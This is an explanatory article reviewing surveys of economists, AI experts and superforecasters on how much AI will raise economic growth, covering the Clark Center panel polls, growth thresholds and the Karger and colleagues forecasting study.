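# Surveys of economists on the probability that AI will accelerate economic growth

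## Growth rates, thresholds and the groups surveyed

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly asked economists whether artificial intelligence will make economies grow faster, by how much, and how likely that is. The fullest of these studies, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), found that economists on average put a 61% chance on moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet their median forecast for US economic growth was about 2.5% a year, close to the recent pace. Some other people think AI could plausibly push world growth above 30% a year, a view described in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025).

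Much of the gap between these estimates is real disagreement, but some of it comes from comparing different measures, such as a middle estimate of US growth over five years and a possible best year of growth for the whole world.

### What the forecasts measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a given period. Real GDP adjusts this total for price changes, and real GDP growth is its yearly percentage change. Differences between growth rates are measured in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 3% is one percentage point, although the rate itself increases by 50%.

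Forecasts covering several years usually use an annualised rate, the constant yearly rate that would produce the same total growth. In a worked example that Karger and colleagues gave their respondents, US GDP rose 2.5% in one year and 2.9% in the next, or 5.47% over the two years (1.025 × 1.029 = 1.0547). The annualised rate is 2.70%, because 1.027 × 1.027 also gives 1.0547.

Growth per person is roughly total growth minus population growth. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reports that output per person in the richest countries has grown about 2% a year since 1900. World output has grown faster, at about 3%, because population has risen and poorer countries have been catching up. A forecast can look different depending on whether it is compared with total or per-person growth. US output grew by an average of 4.06% a year from 1951 to 1973, but the population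 was growing faster then, so the same total growth today would mean a larger yearly gain per person.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a firm produces 1% more with the same staff and machines, its TFP has risen 1%. Economists use TFP as the standard measure of what technology contributes, since GDP can also rise because more people work or firms buy more equipment. TFP grows much more slowly than GDP, and its recent growth in the United States has been about 1% a year, so an extra half a percentage point is a large change.

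"Trend" is the growth rate that would continue if nothing unusual happened, and people choose different baselines for it. Recent US growth has averaged 2.4% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The economists' 2.5% is only 0.1 percentage points above the recent average and about 0.5 points above the typical medium-run forecast.

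### A higher level or a faster rate

AI could make an economy richer without permanently raising its growth rate. Suppose an economy with an output of 100 grows 2% a year, and AI makes it 10% more productive over ten years, after which growth returns to 2%. Economists call this a level effect. If AI instead raises the growth rate to 3% permanently, that is a growth effect. After ten years, output is almost the same in the two cases, at 134.1 and 134.4. After thirty years, it is 199 and 243, and the gap keeps widening.

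A ten-year forecast cannot show whether a rise in growth would be temporary or lasting. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) says that earlier technologies of broad use, including electricity and computers, had mainly level effects, meaning that living standards jumped and growth then settled back towards its old rate. Arguments for explosive growth usually require something more, such as AI that speeds up research.

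The two kinds of number are easy to mix up. The same commentary compares MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's projection that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% with economist Anton Korinek's scenarios in which GDP grows 18% a year, and puts the difference at 25-fold. But Acemoglu's 0.71% is a total for ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. On a yearly basis the ratio is closer to 250, and even that compares an addition to productivity growth with the growth of the whole economy.

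Doubling times make growth rates easier to compare. An economy that grows at a rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 10 years (start = 1) | Size after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 3.5% | 20 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 15% | 5 | 4.0 | 33 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 14 | 706 |

An extra percentage point of growth, sustained for a generation, would raise living standards considerably, but growth would still be far below the rates in the lower half of the table. At 2.5% a year, the economy doubles perhaps three times in a lifetime, compared with about four times in a decade at 30%.

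### Where the 15% and 30% thresholds come from

The 30% threshold comes from work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which also funded the study by Karger and colleagues. Its staff wanted to know how soon "transformative" AI might arrive. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, had defined this as AI that raises growth in world output to roughly 20–30% a year, about ten times the current pace. Davidson, a colleague, then asked whether the world economy might grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100, and called this explosive growth.

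The 30% threshold is a convention, but Davidson's reading of history gives some reason for choosing it. World growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Each tenfold rise came much sooner than the one before, and the next would bring growth to 30%. Davidson treats this extrapolation as naive and weighs it against 150 years of steady growth in the richest countries.

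Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, later tightened the definition by counting a year as explosive only if world output exceeds 130% of its maximum in all earlier years. This excludes quick recoveries from a crash. For example, if output fell from 100 to 75 and returned to 100 the next year, it would grow by 33% that year without exceeding its earlier peak. In the *Explosive Growth Bet* between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, Barnett wins if world output passes the same 130% test in any single year up to 2043, or if world energy consumption makes a similar jump.

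The Forecasting Research Institute used the 15% threshold in a forecasting tournament it ran in 2022. It asked whether world real GDP in any year before 2100 would exceed 115% of the highest figure for any full prior year (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Growth of 15% is half of Davidson's threshold and about five times the world's trend. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll, the philosopher William MacAskill and three others used 15% again in their *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), this time for US real GDP per person. Their threshold applies to any quarter up to the end of 2033, measured against the highest level reached at least a year earlier.

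Questions about US growth and world growth can resolve differently even when they use the same percentage threshold. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market prices. If it grew 15% in a year while everyone else grew 3%, the world economy would grow only about 6%, and the question about world output would resolve as "no".

The length of the period matters at least as much. Karger and colleagues asked for annualised growth over five years, which dilutes the effect of one extraordinary year. Four years at 2.5% and one at 15% give an annualised rate of 4.9%, and raising the fast year to 30% brings it only to 7.5%. A question about "any year before 2100" has the opposite effect, since it gives the event dozens of chances to happen. A person could therefore forecast a five-year average far below 15% and, without contradiction, think a single year above 15% fairly likely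 this century.

### Who answered

The economists come from two main sources. The Kent Clark Center, at the University of Chicago's business school, keeps standing panels of prominent economists in the United States and Europe and publishes each member's vote by name. Karger and colleagues recruited more widely, from researchers who publish on AI or on growth, conference speakers, faculty at leading departments and a few well-known economists. Their final sample had 69 economists.

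They put the same questions to three other groups. The 52 "AI experts" worked at AI companies or researched AI policy. The 38 superforecasters had made unusually accurate predictions in past tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about a year. Hadshar cautions that there is little evidence on whether such skill carries over to technical subjects or distant dates. The third group was 401 members of the general public.

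The meaning of "expert" varies between surveys. The 89 experts in the 2022 tournament were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and existential risk generally, so their answers on growth do not represent the views of the economics profession.

The people who discuss growth of 15% or 30% are mostly outside these samples. They include researchers such as Davidson and company heads such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports that Amodei has spoken of 10–15% a year. These people published because they had a view, rather than being selected at random. Their numbers are therefore evidence of what some informed people believe, but not of how common the belief is.

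### Three ways of asking

The simplest survey questions ask economists whether they agree with a statement. The Kent Clark Center asked its US panel whether AI adoption would bring "a substantial increase in the growth rates of real per capita income" in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. The statement gave no figure for "substantial", so an economist who had half a percentage point in mind and one who had three points in mind could both have agreed. The time span also varies between polls. The statement in *AI and Productivity Growth*, an earlier Kent Clark Center poll of its European panel, concerned AI use over ten years and growth over the following two decades.

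The center weights the votes by each member's confidence, which is different from the probability that the claim is true. A member can be very confident that the right answer is "uncertain". The share who agree isn't a probability either. If 60% of a panel agree, each of them may think the claim is just likelier than not, or nearly certain. Darrell Duffie of Stanford commented that he chose "agree" despite uncertainty around a median scenario of higher income, and a simple tally would count his vote the same as a firm conviction.

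A second form asks for a best estimate. The Kent Clark Center (2025) asked 47 panel members to predict US real GDP growth over 2025, and Karger and colleagues likewise asked for a single middle value for TFP growth. A numerical answer removes the ambiguity of "substantial", but it doesn't show how likely the economist thinks much higher or lower growth is. An economist who sees a 90% chance of 2.5% growth and a 10% chance of 30% growth has a median forecast of 2.5%, the same as a colleague who also expects 2.5% but thinks 30% impossible. The first economist's mean forecast would be 5.25%, but these surveys report medians.

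A median of 2.5% rules out the belief that explosive growth is more likely than not over the period, but not the belief that it has a one-in-ten chance. The latter belief would be very important to a finance ministry or a pension fund.

Researchers have to ask for probabilities to learn how likely respondents think acceleration is. They can name a threshold and a date, as the 2022 tournament did, or ask for quantiles, the values that the outcome has a given chance of falling below. Karger and colleagues asked for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of GDP growth. A respondent whose 90th percentile is 5% sees a 10% chance of growth above 5%.

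Quantiles give little information about outcomes far beyond the outermost one. In an older survey that Davidson examined, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. These answers were consistent with a 9% chance of explosive growth. A bell-shaped curve fitted to the same answers put the chance far below 1%. Davidson thought the lower figure was closer to what the experts believed, but it depended mostly on the choice of curve, and nobody had asked the experts about explosive growth.

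Asking directly about the threshold avoids the curve-fitting, but people are not very consistent about rare events. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked about growth above 15% twice in one survey, once by 2100 and once by 2070 under the label "transformative AI". Any such growth by 2070 would also count by 2100, so the probability for 2100 should be at least as high. The median superforecaster gave 3% for 2100 and 3.8% for 2070, and the median expert gave 10% and 16%. The label seems to have affected the answers more than the extra thirty years did.

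Many probabilities are also conditional, meaning they assume some event has already happened. For example, on the public forecasting site Metaculus, the question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* asks about a rise of 30% or more in at least one of the 15 years after such AI arrives. Users put the chance at 59%. The economists' 2.5% is unconditional, so it also takes into account the uncertainty about whether human-level AI will arrive.

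Bets give a rougher kind of probability. In the wager between Moll, MacAskill and the others, the side expecting fast growth staked $60,000 against $240,000, which implies a 20% chance of fast growth. The bet makes sense for that side if it thinks the chance is higher than 20%, and for the other side if it thinks the chance is lower, so 20% lies somewhere between their estimates.

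## Panels asked whether AI will raise growth substantially

The Kent Clark Center has polled its American and European panels on AI and growth twice, in 2023 and in late 2025. Panellists choose one of five responses to each statement, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The first statement in 2023 was that "use of artificial intelligence over the next ten years" would bring "a substantial increase in the growth rates of real per capita income" in the United States and Western Europe "over the subsequent two decades". Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley, who agreed, noted in a comment that those two decades would run from 2033 to 2053. The second statement was that AI would affect growth over those two decades substantially more than the internet had over the previous two.

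The late-2025 statement kept the phrase "substantial increase" but moved the date much closer, to "the next ten years". On the US panel, 4% strongly agreed, 42% agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. The European figures were 2%, 42%, 50% and 6%. The table compares these with the 2023 results, which are counts of the named votes the center published, 38 from the US panel and 39 from the European one.

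| Panel and statement | Agree or strongly agree | Uncertain | Disagree or strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2023: substantial increase, about 2033–2053 | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| Europe, 2023: same statement | 42% | 53% | 5% |
| US, late 2025: substantial increase, next ten years | 46% | 47% | 8% |
| Europe, late 2025: same statement | 44% | 50% | 6% |
| US, 2023: substantially bigger impact than the internet | 20% | 69% | 11% |
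| Europe, 2023: same statement | 15% | 76% | 9% |

### How confidence weighting works

These percentages are shares of total confidence, not of people. Each panellist gives a confidence score of up to 10 with their answer, and the center divides the total score behind each answer by the total of all the scores.

In a hypothetical panel of three, Ana agrees with a confidence of 9, Ben is uncertain with a confidence of 3, and Clara disagrees with a confidence of 3. With one vote each, every answer would get 33%. The scores total 15, so the result weighted by confidence is 60% agree, 20% uncertain and 20% disagree. If Ben became very sure that nobody can know the answer and raised his score to 9, agreement would fall to 43% and "uncertain" would rise to 43%, even though nobody had changed their view of AI.

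In 2023 Caroline Hoxby of Stanford voted "uncertain" with a confidence of 10, commenting that she had seen no convincing analysis. When votes were weighted by confidence, hers counted ten times as much as that of Darrell Duffie, who voted "agree" with a confidence of 1.

The weighting usually makes little difference across a whole panel. In the Kent Clark Center's 2023 US poll, 18 of 38 panellists (47%) agreed with the first statement, and they made up 46% of the weighted vote. The weighting matters more when a few people hold a view strongly. Nicholas Bloom of Stanford was the only member of the European panel to reject the first statement. He was 2.6% of the voters but supplied 5% of the weighted vote, because he strongly disagreed with a confidence of 10.

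### Bloom's case against

Bloom wrote in the Kent Clark Center's 2023 poll, "I wish it would, but the data is against this." He argued that GDP growth has been slowing since the 1950s despite many amazing innovations, and that ten years is far too short a time for any big invention to change GDP.

The first two reasons are based on the track record of earlier technologies. If seventy years of impressive technology did not visibly accelerate growth, the arrival of another impressive technology is weak evidence that growth will accelerate. This is a good reason to start from a low probability. But the earlier inventions may still have helped, because growth might have slowed even more without them. The argument also assumes that AI is like earlier inventions, which people who expect explosive growth dispute.

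The third reason fits the statement badly, since its time frame ran to about 2053. Bloom may have read the statement as a claim about the next ten years, and others seem to have done the same. Steven Kaplan of Chicago voted "uncertain" and called the net effect "in next ten years" promising. Eric Maskin of Harvard was also uncertain, because he thought AI would most likely raise growth rates very substantially eventually but might take more than ten years to do it.

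These readings make the two polls hard to compare. At face value, about the same share of economists now expect a substantial increase by 2035 as expected one between 2033 and 2053 in the 2023 poll, so the panels' expectations have moved earlier by a decade or more. But if many panellists in 2023 were thinking of the next ten years, they answered nearly the same question twice and their views hardly changed. The panels' membership also changed. Ten of the 45 economists on the later US list were not on the earlier one, and Bloom had left the European list.

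### The comparison with the internet

The second statement in 2023 compared AI with the internet, which doesn't give "substantial" even a rough size because economists disagree about how much the internet raised growth. Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute and Christian Leuz of Chicago Booth both voted "uncertain" for that reason. Richard Thaler, also at Chicago Booth, disagreed with the statement, though with the lowest possible confidence, and asked why AI should "move the needle" if the internet and the smartphone had not.

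Across the two panels, 35 economists agreed or strongly agreed that AI would bring a substantial increase in growth. The votes are named, so they can be matched with the same economists' answers on whether AI's impact would be substantially bigger than the internet's. Of the 35, 8 agreed, 23 were uncertain and 4 disagreed. Those four evidently thought an increase could be substantial without being much larger than the internet's, and in its late-2025 column the center described the internet's impact on trend productivity growth as still debated after thirty years. So at least some of the 35 probably had a modest increase in mind.

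Daron Acemoglu was uncertain about the first statement but agreed with the second, commenting that AI in its current direction may slow growth in many emerging economies. His agreement with the comparison may not have been a forecast of faster growth, since an impact can be negative.

### Panellists who commented both times

Blanchard changed his view most clearly. In 2023 he was uncertain, with a confidence of 7, because apparent breakthroughs do not always raise measured TFP. In late 2025 he agreed, and in the Kent Clark Center's European poll he put a probability above one half on AI raising productivity growth by "0.5% or more", which presumably means half a percentage point a year. No other panellist in either poll gave a probability for an effect of a specific size. Blanchard added that he meant productivity growth and "not necessarily output growth". The two can differ if, for example,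 people produce more per hour but work fewer hours, and the statement he agreed with was about income.

Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics voted "uncertain" in 2023 with a confidence of 9, because estimates of how fast new technologies affect growth have very wide margins. In late 2025 he still thought the margins were wide, but he gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 for the addition to productivity growth and called it significant. Patrick Honohan of Trinity College Dublin found the experience with language models "not all that encouraging" in 2023. Two years later he gave reasons for faster growth, beginning with spending on building AI tools. That spending counts towards GDP immediately, so it could raise growth before AI makes anyone more productive.

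Others became more doubtful. Acemoglu went from uncertain to disagreeing, although his reasons hardly changed. In 2023 he saw no evidence that firms could use language models effectively in production. In late 2025, in the Kent Clark Center's US poll, he wrote that the applications needed for substantial growth "aren't around yet" and that complex organisations would take time to adopt them. The later question's shorter deadline of ten years could by itself explain his change of answer. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley agreed with the statement in 2023, but his later comment lists ways AI could lower productivity, such as by reducing education or through models trained on junk data from other models.

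Chad Syverson of Chicago Booth, who joined the US panel between the two polls, expected substantial gains but thought official figures would probably understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later. If he is right, a correct forecast of faster growth could look wrong for several years.

### A survey that used growth bands

In May 2023, the Centre for Macroeconomics and the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CfM-CEPR), two research bodies in London, asked their European panel how recent developments in AI would affect world growth "as they mature over the upcoming decade". Of the 27 members who answered, 64% thought AI would increase growth to 4–6% a year, and 36% expected no significant effect (Ilzetzki and Jain, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and the Economy*).

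The band starts at 4%, which is also the average growth rate over the past few decades that Ilzetzki and Jain use for comparison. The 64% therefore doesn't distinguish panellists who expected growth to rise from 4% to 4.1%, which is close to "no significant effect", from those who expected it to rise by half, to 6%. This makes the band less precise than it looks next to the Clark Center's "substantial".

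The baseline also makes the answers harder to interpret. Average world growth is nearer 3% in other long-run estimates, including the one Davidson used. A panellist who chose the 4–6% band was forecasting an increase of at least one percentage point if they had 3% in mind, but possibly almost no increase if they had 4% in mind.

The answers are hard to sort. Robert Kollmann of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, for example, thought AI was unlikely to affect the long-run trend of world growth but could raise growth slightly, by about "0.5". Growth of 4.5% falls well inside the upper band, but an unchanged trend sounds like the other answer.

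Most of the panel also had little confidence in their forecasts. Andrea Ferrero of Oxford expected a significant impact on the economy but was "not really sure how". Reis, who also sits on this panel, thought "not confident" was the most relevant part of his answer. The survey is reasonable evidence that few of these economists expected AI to slow the world economy down, but it doesn't reliably show how much faster they thought it would grow.

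### Chief economists on productivity in 2026

The World Economic Forum surveys chief economists, most of whom work for banks, companies and international organisations. For the January 2026 edition of the Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook*, 36 of them answered between 19 November and 3 December 2025. The Forum asked how long AI would take to generate "meaningful productivity gains" in each region. For the United States, 79% said two years or less, including 55% who said one year. For China, 81% said two years or less.

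The possible answers ranged from one year to five or more, so a chief economist who doubted that the gains would come could only choose the longest delay. The 79% figure therefore reflects views about timing, and the gap between it and the 46% from the Clark Center's US panel doesn't show that the chief economists were much more optimistic.

"Meaningful" is also no clearer than "substantial". Grosskurth and Di Battista asked several of the Forum's chief economists for details in *Chief economists have clear ideas about where AI will boost productivity*. Gregory Daco of the consultancy EY replied that AI could raise labour productivity across the US economy by a total of 1.5% to 3% over the next decade, or 0.15 to 0.3 percentage points a year. Daco also cited research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that put the early boost from generative AI at roughly 1.3%, already most of his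 lower estimate, provided workers put the time they save to productive use.

The respondents did not expect a boom either. In the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists Perceive Relative Resilience but Remain Concerned about Asset Prices, Debt* (2026), 55% thought meaningful gains would arrive in the United States within a year, but only 11% expected strong US growth over that period. Most of those who expected gains soon must have thought them too small, or too slow to spread, to raise growth much in that time.

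Expectations about timing then shifted later and then earlier. The World Economic Forum's *Global Economic Outlook Hangs in Balance between Geopolitical Headwinds and AI boost* (2026) reports that in an April survey, 92% of chief economists expected more use of AI over the coming year, but they now thought productivity gains would take longer in every industry except information technology and education. By September they again expected gains sooner in industries including agriculture, mining and construction, and 69% expected meaningful gains within 12 months, according to webindia123's *AI adoption set to accelerate, but data centres may not deliver comparable* (2026). These swings deserve little weight, because in a survey of 36 people one changed answer moves the result by almost three percentage points.

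### What "substantial" leaves open

Several panellists commented on the word "substantial", which the center did not quantify. Antonio Fatás of INSEAD called it "key", because he expected higher growth "by an amount which is not that large". Ivan Werning of MIT was confident that the overall effect would be positive but unsure whether it would be substantial. Half a point was enough for Blanchard to agree, but Kollmann described a half-point rise in world growth as slight.

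Economists with very different forecasts can all answer "agree". Suppose income per person would grow 2% a year without AI, making it 22% higher after ten years. One economist expects AI to add half a percentage point a year, which would make incomes 28% higher. Another expects growth of 30% a year, which would make them about 14 times as high. Both could tick "agree", and their answers would count the same if they were equally confident.

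Probably few of the panellists who agreed had anything close to 30% in mind. The largest figure in the late-2025 comments is 1.3 percentage points, the top of Reis's range. But only Reis and Blanchard gave numbers, and people with unusual forecasts may prefer not to share them in a public poll.

"Increase" is also ambiguous. John Vickers of Oxford, who agreed in 2023, assumed that it meant an increase relative to a world without AI. Jan Eeckhout of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, who also agreed, was certain that AI would raise growth in that sense but unsure whether growth would exceed the rates of past decades. A panelist's answer could depend on which comparison they make. If an ageing workforce would otherwise cut growth from 2% to 1.5%, and AI keeps it at 2%, then AI has raised growth by half a percentage point on Vickers's reading, even though growth is no higher than before.

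The word "income" is also ambiguous. James Stock of Harvard said that his answer concerned national income, which includes corporate profits, and that he was less sure even of the direction for personal income. Judith Chevalier of Yale added, "On average!"

The polls are still good evidence about the direction of AI's effect on growth. In both years, no more than 8% of the weighted vote on either the US or the European panel rejected a substantial increase, and many of the uncertain economists doubted how large the increase would be or when it would come, not whether AI would raise growth. The polls also show that the profession is divided, with nearly everyone either agreeing or uncertain and neither group clearly larger. A repeated poll could track changes in opinion if the center kept the wording and most of the panel the same, but it did not do so between 2023 and 2025.

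The panels' answers cannot show how much growth economists expect, or how likely they think it is. An economist who expected 2.5% growth, the median forecast Karger and colleagues found, could reasonably have agreed or disagreed with the Clark Center's statement. That forecast is far enough above the usual medium-run baseline to justify agreeing by Blanchard's standard, but it is hardly above recent US growth.

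## The 2025–26 study of economists, AI experts and superforecasters

Karger and colleagues asked economists for numerical forecasts rather than whether they agreed with a statement. Respondents forecast US growth for two five-year periods and gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They then forecast growth again under each of these three scenarios. The survey ran from October 2025 to the end of February 2026, and respondents took eight hours on average to complete it.

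### Recruitment and pay

The researchers contacted 4,866 economists and AI specialists, of whom 147, or 3%, completed the survey. They kept the responses of those who met their criteria, who were 69 economists, 27 researchers and engineers from AI companies, and 25 AI policy researchers from American think tanks and similar institutions. The study groups the last two as 52 "AI experts", so almost half of its AI experts do not build AI. Among superforecasters, 38 of 54 completed the survey, as did 401 of 1,395 members of the public.

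To qualify, an economist needed a PhD, a job as an economist at an organisation in an OECD country (one of a group of mostly rich countries), and either 300 citations or a post at one of the top 100 economics institutions. Of the 69 economists, 24 worked on the economics of AI and 43 on growth and technology more broadly. Karger and colleagues also invited the Nobel laureates in economics, every current and former member of the Clark Center's US panel, and 200 highly ranked authors at American institutions. Only two of these well-known economists are in the final sample.

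Experts earned $100 an hour for between five and ten hours. Superforecasters earned $60 an hour. Members of the public got $30 for the whole survey, and later participants got $40. The researchers also offered prizes of $100 to $500 for the best written explanations. None of the payments they describe depended on forecast accuracy.

### Checks and weights

Before analysing the answers, the researchers tested each person's forecasts for consistency. For example, someone who expects 2% growth if AI progress is slow and 4% if it is rapid cannot sensibly expect 5% overall. Another test flagged forecasts of GDP growth below −2% or above 30%. The researchers emailed the economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers failed a test and invited them to review their answers, but said they did not have to change anything. They then removed only forecasts whose overall figure still lay outside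 the range of the person's own scenario figures, as in the example.

This process lowered some of the medians slightly. The median economist's growth forecast for 2025–2029 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, and the superforecasters' forecast for 2045–2049 fell from 4.5% to 4.0%. The 30% limit probably contributed little to these declines, since a person who cuts a forecast from 35% to 20% doesn't change the median. But the limit shows that the researchers thought a forecast of explosive growth was unusual enough to be a possible typing error.

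The researchers also reweighted the economists' answers because participants differed from the full invitation list. Only 26% of participants had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57% of the list, and 35% worked in North America, compared with 55%. More experienced and North American economists therefore count for more in the results. Individual weights ranged from 0.5% to 6.1% of the total, compared with 1.4% each under equal weighting.

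Reweighting left the unconditional forecasts at 2.5%, but in the rapid scenario it lowered the economists' median growth forecast for 2045–2049 from 4.0% to 3.5%. This reduced the apparent effect of rapid AI progress on growth in that period by a third, from 1.5 percentage points to 1.0. Karger and colleagues describe the effect of reweighting on their results as minimal, which fits the unconditional forecasts better than the rapid scenario.

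### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030. Each covers research, general problem-solving, creative work, acting independently and robotics.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated labs, with human assistants, quickly improve solar cells | Shortens years of research to months, weeks or days |
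| Freelance software work | Handles half of the jobs that take a person eight hours | Handles almost all jobs of up to five days | Outperforms every human freelancer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Full-length novels that need only normal editing | Prize-winning novels, with the book and film contracts negotiated too |
| Household robots | Unload a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home, as fast and reliably as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |
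| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis also go off-road and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

A capability counts only if the computing costs no more than the 2025 salary of a suitable professional working for the same length of time, and the AI is usually at least as reliable as people who do the task for a living. A robot that cleaned kitchens perfectly for $500 an hour would be too expensive to count.

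The scenarios don't specify how widely people use the technology. Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep AI from doing work it was capable of. An economist could therefore accept that AI bookkeepers would be cheaper and better than human ones in 2030 and still expect most firms to employ humans for the job. If respondents had been required to assume wide use, the rapid scenario would have determined much of their answer about growth.

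Thinking Aides' *Groupthink*, a blog post by a linguist, objects that all three scenarios are too optimistic, and that literature reviews of graduate standard by 2030 would be moderate rather than slow progress. This looks wrong, at least for software. According to the correct answer in the survey's quiz on the current state of AI, in August 2025 AI could complete software tasks of about two hours more than half of the time. Completing half of all eight-hour freelance jobs would take roughly a fourfold increase in task length over more than five years.

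Average probabilities for the three scenarios were similar in every group.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The AI experts were hardly more optimistic about AI than the economists. Opinions differed much more within each group than between the two. For example, a quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more.

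For these figures, respondents imagined a panel of experts choosing, at the end of 2030, the scenario that best matched the world. They then gave the probability that each scenario would get the most votes. This gives the question a definite way to resolve, but respondents had to predict other people's opinions, so the figures are not quite probabilities that AI will reach a given level.

They also saw the results of an earlier survey, in which the average expert thought 22.3% of such a panel would choose the rapid scenario. This is a share of votes, not a probability of winning. If everyone were certain that the rapid scenario would get 22% of the votes and the moderate one 48%, the rapid scenario would have zero probability of coming first. The economists' 14% is therefore not necessarily more pessimistic than the 22.3%, and some respondents may have confused the two quantities.

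### What the growth question covers

The question began, "What will be the annualized change, in percent, in the real Gross Domestic Product". It concerned the United States and covered two periods, one from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030 and the other from the start of 2045 to the start of 2050. For the earlier period, the researchers gave this formula:

annualised growth = (real GDP in 2030 ÷ real GDP in 2025)^(1/5) − 1

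The answers are averages for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, although summaries of the study often label them "2030" and "2050". Respondents gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario, but only the 50th for the slow and moderate scenarios. Anyone who thought human economic activity might end could enter −100%.

The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the earlier growth period, 2025–2029, finishes at the start of that year. In the rapid scenario, AI might therefore not reach its full abilities until after that period. Most of the period's first year had also passed when the survey opened. A forecast of 3.3% growth for 2025–2029 covers the years leading up to very capable AI, so people could expect a boom from such AI without expecting it to show up in that average.

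The problem with the later period is that it leaves out growth from 2030 to 2044. If AI raised growth to 10% a year for those fifteen years and growth then settled at 3%, the economy would more than quadruple by the start of 2045. The correct answer for 2045–2049 would still be 3%, not far from the economists' actual forecast.

Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by a superforecaster who took part in the survey, quotes an economist who expected AI to raise growth most while industries were adopting it. If adoption was largely complete by 2045, this economist wrote, growth in 2045–2050 "would likely be much lower" than if adoption happened in those five years. A low forecast for 2045–2050 can therefore mean either that the respondent expects AI never to do much for growth or that they expect it to raise growth earlier.

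### Median growth forecasts

The table gives the median of each group's 50th-percentile forecasts. It covers the 64 economists, 47 AI experts, 35 superforecasters and 261 members of the public who remained after the consistency checks.

| Group | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, unconditional | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
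| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

All four groups gave nearly the same unconditional forecast for 2025–2029. They differed most about 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario, where the AI experts' median was 1.8 percentage points above the economists' but still only about a sixth of the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

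Karger and colleagues say in their abstract that experts expect growth of "around 4%" in the rapid scenario. That figure combines forecasts from economists and AI experts. The median for economists alone is 3.5%.

The samples are small, so the medians are uncertain. For 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario, the 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance in who was sampled) runs from 3.0% to 4.0% for economists, from 2.8% to 5.0% for superforecasters and from 3.5% to 7.0% for AI experts. The superforecasters may not really differ from the economists. The AI experts probably do expect more growth, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain. They also disagreed more among themselves, and a quarter forecast growth of 10% or more.

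Economists expected growth of 2.0% in 2025–2029 if AI progress is slow and 2.6% if it is moderate. Weighting the three scenario medians by the economists' average probabilities gives 0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3%, or about 2.5%, which fits their unconditional forecast well. That forecast is close to the recent growth rate, even though they expect AI to improve considerably, because they think growth would be only 0.6 percentage points higher with moderate progress than with slow progress.

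The researchers also split up the variation in the forecasts to see whether people disagreed more about AI or about its economic effects.

### Productivity forecasts

Respondents also forecast TFP growth for private businesses outside farming. The recent rate, averaged over five years, was 0.97%.

| Group | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, unconditional | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
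|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 1.2% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| General public | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

The economists expect a bigger change in total factor productivity (TFP) growth than in GDP growth. Their unconditional forecast for 2045–2049 is about half a percentage point above the recent rate, so TFP would grow roughly 50% faster. Karger and colleagues compare this with the late 1990s, when information technology arguably added 0.65 points to annual TFP growth. They describe the economists' implied acceleration as about half that size by 2030 and equal to it by 2050. Measured from the recent rate of 0.97%, the acceleration is closer to a third of that size by 2030 and four-fifths by 2050.

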